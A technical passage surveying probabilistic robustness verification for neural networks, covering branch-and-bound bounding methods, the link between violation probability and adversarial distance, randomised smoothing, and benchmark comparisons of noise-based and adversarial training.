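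The samples only influence where the cuts go. CROWN still has to prove that a box is safe or violating, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but can't make a bound wrong.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with five Gaussian inputs, the method ran for between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes and left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. ProbStar, an earlier tool for ReLU networks, left more undecided in every case, between 4.6% and 12.0%. Basic branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine. That baseline always halves the longest side, while PV chooses the side more carefully, so this result doesn't show how PV would have done. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on one of the nine networks.

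These intervals can't be compared directly with those in the table above because the input distributions and the properties are different. Both papers use the name "property 2 of ACAS Xu", but Boetius and colleagues count a violation when "clear of conflict" has the highest score, and Li and colleagues count one when it has the lowest.

The second test was a controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. The undecided probability ranged from 7.9% after 13 seconds to 65% after 34 seconds, so in the worst case the guaranteed interval covers about two thirds of all possible values. Li and colleagues stopped splitting boxes once their probability fell below 10⁻³. A longer run could have narrowed the interval, but they acknowledge that the growth in the number of boxes still limits the method.

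### Splitting on neurons

Exact verifiers often avoid this growth by splitting on the signs of neurons instead of on the inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) also splits on neuron signs, then bounds the probability of a violation in each resulting region.

In the steeper variant of the two-input example, used earlier for the exceedance curve, a third neuron adds 4 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) to the output, and the output limit is 1.5. An input is safe if this neuron's sum is negative and violates the property otherwise. A single split on the neuron therefore decides every input, while splitting the input space into boxes would always leave some of the diagonal boundary undecided.

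As in exact verification, the method always finishes because there are finitely many neurons to split on. Once they all have fixed signs, the two bounds are equal. The method can therefore also decide requirements that hold with exact equality, which PV can fail to decide. At c = 2, the two-input network is linear on the whole square, and the probability that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 is exactly 0. The upper bound is 0 even though the property is SAT, because the method bounds the probability of the violating region without proving that the region is empty.

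The drawback is that the regions' probability is difficult to calculate exactly with hundreds of inputs, because the regions are no longer boxes and their sides slope in many directions. In the experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated these probabilities by sampling, so the reported results hold only with high confidence (above 99.99% for nearly all problems) rather than with the certainty the theorem guarantees.

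They added Gaussian noise to inputs and tested whether the property held with probability at least 95%, with a limit of two minutes per problem. The table's last column gives the better result from BaB-prob's two versions on each benchmark, which slightly favours BaB-prob.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Solved by PV | Solved by BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised networks | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
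| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST classifiers | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting the input region into boxes works better with four or five inputs, while splitting on neurons works far better with thirty or more. On CIFAR-100, however, PROVEN, an older method that computes linear bounds once and never splits, already solved 49% of the problems in a fraction of a second, so much of the success there did not come from splitting.

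A violation probability of up to 5% is also a lenient requirement. If 180 random draws contain no violation, we can conclude with 99.99% confidence that the violation probability is at most 5%. For networks that rarely fail, plain sampling would have supported the same conclusion at about the same confidence. If BaB-prob calculated the region probabilities exactly, or bounded them with certainty, its bounds on the violation probability would be certain too, which sampling can't achieve.

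### Bounds that hold only with high confidence

Some methods give up certainty but still use a verifier for part of the computation. One is CountingProVe, from Marzari and colleagues' 2023 paper. It repeatedly splits the input region in two and keeps one part at random, until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count of the violating inputs. Each violating input is kept at each split with probability one half, so after k splits the method multiplies the count by 2ᵏ. The resulting estimate is correct on average, however unevenly the splits divide the violations.

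The method gets a lower bound by multiplying the result of each run by 2^(−β) and taking the smallest of t runs. By Markov's inequality, each scaled result exceeds the true value with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest is too high only if all t are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound. Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for the whole interval, but each bound can fail with probability up to 0.8%, so the argument supports only about 98.4% for both together.

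On five ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe took about four hours and produced intervals between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points wide. On three other networks of the same family, PV produced intervals between 0.2 and 0.6 points wide after one hour, even though its guarantee is stronger.

PT-LiRPA, the method in Marzari and colleagues' 2025 paper, uses sampling inside the verifier. Linear bounds depend on the range of each neuron's weighted sum, and the usual ranges are too wide because they must cover every possible input. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random inputs and takes the smallest and largest observed values as the range. These narrower ranges give tighter bounds on the output, but they may exclude values produced by rare inputs.

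A result from statistics limits how many inputs they leave out. According to the paper, if a neuron's range comes from n random inputs, it covers at least a fraction R of the region with confidence

ψ = 1 − Rⁿ.

For R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, this requires about 4,600 inputs. However, the formula is the standard one for a single end of a range, and covering both ends at once with the same confidence takes about 6,600 inputs. In the paper's formula for a whole network, the required number of inputs also grows with the number of neurons. For 300 neurons, 99% coverage and 99% confidence, it is about 309,000 random inputs per neuron.

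If PT-LiRPA then proves that the output is safe, we can conclude with 99% confidence that at most 1% of the region violates the property. Plain sampling supports the same conclusion after 459 draws without a violation. The case for PT-LiRPA therefore depends on the paper's further results, which use extreme value theory to estimate how far the true extremes lie beyond the observed ones. These estimates need some assumption about how a neuron behaves near its extremes. In the earlier spike example, a neuron is active only in a square with probability 10⁻⁶. With 100,000 random inputs, there is a 90% chance that none lands in the square, in which case PT-LiRPA would treat the neuron as always off.

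In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could. Marzari and colleagues offer PT-LiRPA for problems that exact verifiers fail to solve, and say they don't mean to compete with worst-case methods.

A scheme published at ICML in 2025 samples data points and checks each one with a local robustness oracle, a verification procedure that determines whether any allowed perturbation of that point changes the label. Sampling therefore only has to cover the variation between data points, not the perturbations of each one.

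In the simplest case, if 300 randomly chosen images all pass verification, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of images have any violating perturbation. The average violation probability is then also at most 1%, whatever distribution the perturbations follow within the allowed range. Testing the same images with random noise could not justify that conclusion, however many samples were used, because the noise can miss a rare violation near every image.

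The scheme requires solving one verification problem per image. If verification is inconclusive for some images, the tester has to count them as failures. With 40 such images out of 200, the 95% upper bound would be about 25%, even if all the others passed. The scheme avoids verifying the whole input space at once, but it still needs a network for which local verification usually succeeds.

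## What the violation probability says about worst-case inputs

An attacker with access to the gradient of s can move step by step towards a violation instead of drawing inputs at random from p, and the number of steps needed has little to do with how rare violations are. For example, the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 in *PRBench* withstood about 98% of small random perturbations, but its accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack.

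### The objection and the reply

Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit this case. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) object more strongly in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They argue that measures based on a chosen input distribution may not suit safety-critical applications, because these usually require worst-case analysis and adversarial examples often fill only a negligible part of the input space.

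Their own measure applies probability to the network instead of the input. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and they measure the probability that a network drawn from this distribution has any violation in E. To estimate this probability, they repeatedly draw a set of weights, run an exact verifier on the resulting network, and take the share of SAT verdicts. By a Chernoff bound, 738 verifications are enough to get within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, and their method can stop earlier when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

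This measure accounts for an adversary because each verdict covers every allowed input. But each sample requires solving a verification problem, and for an ordinary network with fixed weights the measure can only be 0 or 1, which is the same as the exact verdict.

The reply to the objection is that many inputs do not come from an adversary and that users have to accept some risk, as in Webb and colleagues' example of the self-driving car. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) make this case for medical images, which a badly focused camera or ageing equipment can degrade.

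On PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes, a ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was only 66.03% when the images were out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but scored only 40.74% under motion blur. Two networks and one dataset are limited evidence, but failures this common are a problem even without an attacker.

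### From a probability to a distance

Whether a low violation probability also gives protection against attackers depends on the shape of the violation set. The simplest case is a flat boundary at distance d from the original input, with every input beyond it a violation. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independently for each input value. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this component is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. So

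I = Φ(−d/σ), or equivalently d = −σ Φ⁻¹(I),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this relation to explain why adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary images.

The length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√n, so it grows with the number of input values n, even though n does not appear in the formula. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the length is about 5.54 when σ = 0.1.

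| Violation probability | Distance to the flat boundary | Distance as a share of typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 4% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.48 | 9% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.60 | 11% |
| e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) | 2.22 | 40% |

If the violation probability is one in a million, the nearest violation is therefore less than a tenth as far from the original image as a typical noisy copy is. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values, an attacker can reach it by changing each value by 0.0086, or about 2 of the 255 brightness steps, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 steps. A network could thus classify almost every visibly noisy copy of an image correctly and still fail on a copy that looks unchanged. Even at the cut-off that Webb and colleagues used on MNIST (last row), the boundary is less than half as far away as a typical noisy copy.

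Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts the distance to the nearest error. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance they found was close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. The measured distances are upper limits on the true ones, because a better attack might find a closer error.

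For individual images, the distance to an error can differ a lot from the prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the label would change to "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and the attack produced that change at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024. The formula used only the frequency of the poodle label, so it did not limit how close other errors could be.

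The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result without assuming a flat boundary. If the violation probability I is below one half, at least half of all noisy inputs lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(I) of a violation. With σ = 0.1 and I = 10⁻⁶, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.48 of a violation, for any network. The bound applies to distances from the noisy images, not from the original image.

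The error rate in noise also gives a practical test for claimed defences. If a network's noisy images are typically far from any error, its error rate in noise must be very low. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had only disrupted the gradients attacks rely on, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The test can occasionally reject a real improvement. On MNIST, they found that an adversarially trained network had become more robust to small perturbations but no better in noise, which they attribute to its boundary being far from flat.

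### Why rarity alone gives no minimum distance

The isoperimetric inequality gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest violation, but not a lower bound. The violation probability cannot give a lower bound either without an assumption about the network.

The spike in the splitting example is a violating square of side 0.001 around (0.1, 0.1), with probability 10⁻⁶. An attacker who starts from (0.1, 0.101) can reach it by changing the second input by 0.0005, while one who starts from (0.9, 0.1) must change the first input by almost 0.8. The violation probability is the same in both cases because its definition does not refer to a starting point.

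The problem remains if we centre the distribution on the starting point, because a network can have a narrower spike even closer to that point. Both the distance and the violation probability can be as close to zero as we like. So if we know only that the violation probability is below some positive number, the nearest violation could be at any distance greater than zero.

### When a small probability rules out violations

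A small probability does rule out deep violations if s cannot change too quickly. Suppose s changes by at most L per unit of distance, and some allowed input x₀ violates the property with depth m, so s(x₀) = m > 0. At distance r from x₀, s is at least m − Lr, so every allowed input within m/L of x₀ also violates the property. These inputs form the part of a ball of radius m/L that lies in E, so I is at least the probability of that part. If I is below that probability for every allowed x₀, no violation of depth m or more exists.

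Shallower violations are still possible, but a margin can rule them out. If s(x₀) ≥ 0, then s ≥ −m throughout the ball of radius m/L around x₀. So if P(s(X) ≥ −m) is below the probability of every ball of radius m/L, the property is UNSAT.

In the two-input example, let distance be the larger of the two input changes (the maximum norm). The output x₁ + x₂ then changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so L = 2, and a margin of 0.02 gives a radius of 0.01. The ball is a square of side 0.02, with area 0.0004. If it is centered on a corner of E, only a quarter of it lies inside E, so its probability is 0.0001. At c = 2.1, s never exceeds −0.1, so no draw comes within the margin. By the 3/N rule, 30,000 such random draws are enough to establish the worst-case verdict, UNSAT, with 95% confidence.

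With 784 inputs it cannot. In the unit cube, a ball of radius 0.01 in the maximum norm is a smaller cube of side 0.02. If it lies in the interior, its probability is

0.02⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹³³²,

and in a corner it is about 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁸. No sampling method can establish that a violation probability is this low. Even if we knew for certain that it was below e⁻²⁵⁰, this would only exclude interior violating balls with a radius above 0.36, more than a third of each pixel's full range.

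The value of L must also hold everywhere in E. Estimating it from the slopes at random inputs would bring back the original problem, because random inputs almost never hit the steep sides of a narrow spike.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does obtain a worst-case guarantee from a probability, even for large images, but the guarantee applies to a different classifier. The standard reference is *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which uses Gaussian noise. Given a base classifier f and an image x, the method works as follows:

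1. Add independent Gaussian noise to x many times and run f on each noisy copy.
2. Return the most common label. The rule that maps x to this label is the smoothed classifier g.
3. Let I be the probability that f gives a noisy copy any other label. If I is below one half, g returns the same label for every image within a Euclidean distance of −σ Φ⁻¹(I) from x.

To see why, suppose an attacker changes x by a vector δ, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is small, the original and shifted clouds overlap heavily, so a label that is very common in one can't be rare in the other. The label's probability drops the most when f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, where it falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), with ‖δ‖ the length of δ. It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p), which is the radius in step 3 with p = 1 − I.

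This radius equals the distance in the table above. The table's values are correct for f only if its boundary is flat. They are guaranteed minimum distances for g whatever the shape of f's boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case. At σ = 0.1, if f has a violation probability of one in a million, no change shorter than 0.48 can alter g's label.

A narrow spike next to x does not affect this guarantee. Even if the attacker moves the image into the spike, nearly all noisy copies land outside it, and their labels outvote the few that land inside.

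The same idea works for other kinds of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a general form of smoothing guarantee, which combines a measure of distance between two noise distributions with a function that converts a probability under one into an allowed distance to the other.

In practice, the violation probability I has to be estimated from samples, which limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/N rule gives I ≤ 0.00003 with 95% confidence, and the radius at σ = 0.1 is 0.40. With σ = 0.5, the same result would give a radius of 2.0, but f would have to recognise images under five times as much noise. The radius is a Euclidean distance, so a change of length 0.40 spread evenly over 3,072 values alters each value by just under 2 brightness steps.

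To benefit from the guarantee, the user has to deploy g, which runs f many times for each image. The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so it does not help if the label is wrong. And f itself may still have violations as close to x as before.

### Training for most perturbations instead of all

Smoothing changes how a trained network is used, whereas training can change the network itself. A training method that improves one kind of robustness may or may not improve the other.

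Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022 to train networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all. They argued that a few rare perturbations cause most of the difficulty of worst-case training, including the drop in accuracy. They aim to minimise the share of images whose violation probability exceeds a chosen tolerance ρ. That share has no useful gradient, so their algorithm instead minimises the conditional value-at-risk of the loss over random perturbations.

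They also gave theoretical reasons to expect a better trade-off. In certain high-dimensional settings, their kind of robustness does not lower accuracy below that of the best possible classifier, whereas worst-case robustness does. They reported that their method outperformed all the alternatives on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points when they required robustness to 99% of perturbations.

Later tests did not confirm this advantage. In *PRBench*, published in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that Robey and colleagues' code included images that the network misclassified even without noise. After excluding those images, they repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The share of images with a violation probability of at most 1% was 92.56% for Robey and colleagues' method, 94.9% for simple training with uniform noise and 98.01% for adversarial training.

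### What *PRBench* found

The benchmark covers 13 training methods, seven datasets and ten network architectures. Its main finding is that adversarial training improves both probabilistic and worst-case robustness, while methods based on random noise improve probabilistic robustness but leave networks with almost no worst-case robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally produces probabilistic robustness as a by-product.

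That conclusion depends on leaving out the images that a network misclassifies without noise. Adversarially trained networks misclassify more of these images. Multiplying clean accuracy by probabilistic robustness gives the share of cases in which the network is right both with and without noise. The last two columns below show this product for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.1 | Right with and without noise up to 0.03 | Right with and without noise up to 0.1 |
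|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 61.65% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 82.32% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91% | 0.0% | 78.62% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 96.59% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 96.54% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, aimed at probability (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 97.01% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

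PGD training uses perturbations that raise the network's loss as much as possible. KL-PGD uses perturbations that change the network's predicted class probabilities the most. AT-PR runs the attack from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the widest region of other adversarial examples.

For noise of up to 0.03, the PGD-trained network does worse overall than the ordinary one, because it loses 11 points of clean accuracy, far more than it gains in robustness to noise. For noise of up to 0.1, it does much better than the ordinary one. So adversarial training reduces the overall risk from random perturbations only when they are large.

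The type of training noise also matters. A network trained with Gaussian noise has a clean accuracy of 93.32%. Under uniform noise of up to 0.08, it is right both with and without the noise in 89.8% of cases, compared with 82.1% for PGD training. At 0.12, the figures are 79.6% and 79.5%. Training with noise may therefore be the better choice for someone concerned only about random noise. It is also faster, taking 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD and 160 for AT-PR.

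A user who does expect attacks has to accept some loss of clean accuracy, from about 7 points for KL-PGD to 21 for ALP, another of the six adversarial methods. Robey and colleagues' method isn't an alternative for this user. Its score of 33.45% against a 20-step PGD attack reflects the weakness of that attack, since the method scored 0.0% against two stronger ones.

Adversarially trained networks also lose more robustness between training images and new ones. For probabilistic robustness at 0.03, the reported gap is 11.4 points with PGD and 4.83 with uniform noise. These gaps probably include errors on unperturbed images as well as lost robustness. PGD's test score on correctly classified images is 99.63%, so its gap on those images alone could be at most 0.37 points.

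### Trading one kind of robustness for the other

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, describes a method that trains on adversarial examples but aims to lower the violation probability. The theory behind it is simpler than it looks. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. In a violation, some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one, so the right class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Losses are never negative, so

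I ≤ average loss under noise / 0.69.

An average loss of 0.1, for example, guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%. Zhang and colleagues write the bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but it reduces to the same inequality, with 0.69 replaced by the smallest loss among the violations.

Minimising the average loss under noise is training with noise. Their method instead finds training examples near each image with a randomised gradient search that favours high-loss inputs. In theory, weighting the examples can correct for this bias, and an appendix shows that the exact weights would turn the method back into training with noise. The exact weights are too hard to compute, so the method uses much more uniform ones. With the suggested setting of 0.001, an example with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of an example with a loss of 0. In practice,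 the method is therefore close to adversarial training with a different way of searching for examples.

The next table compares the new method with PGD training. Each cell gives the PGD result first and the new method's second. The attack is Carlini and Wagner's, which is strong and standard.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 |
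|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.00% / 82.44% | 44.94% / 30.51% | 77.03% / 80.62% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 76.49% / 78.26% | 44.33% / 29.91% | 79.98% / 82.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.50% / 53.54% | 21.18% / 14.87% | 46.90% / 59.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 49.55% / 49.95% | 22.00% / 15.98% | 58.99% / 67.12% |

The new method had the highest probabilistic robustness of nine training methods at every noise scale tested, on all four networks. It beat PGD by at most 1.5 points at scale 0.1 and by up to 12.9 points at scale 0.2. But accuracy under attack fell by 6 to 14 points. Clean accuracy was about the same as with PGD, and 11 to 21 points lower than with ordinary training.

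The weights' contribution to the gains is less clear. Removing them lowered probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% on one CIFAR-100 network but left it almost unchanged on the other. Since the weights differ so little, some of that three-point drop may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Ford and colleagues' results suggest that noise training may have some effect on worst-case robustness, even though it looks useless in the worst-case column of *PRBench*. They trained with stronger Gaussian noise (standard deviation up to 0.4) and found that the nearest errors moved further from the inputs on average, though less far than with adversarial training. Accuracy under an attack of fixed size can stay at zero until the nearest errors move beyond that size, so smaller improvements may not show up in it.

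They also found that both kinds of training reduced accuracy under some disturbances. Under the most severe contrast change in a standard set of image corruptions, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 85.7% of images correctly, compared with 55.3% for the adversarially trained one. Training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on noisy images but considerably reduced it under severe fog and contrast changes.
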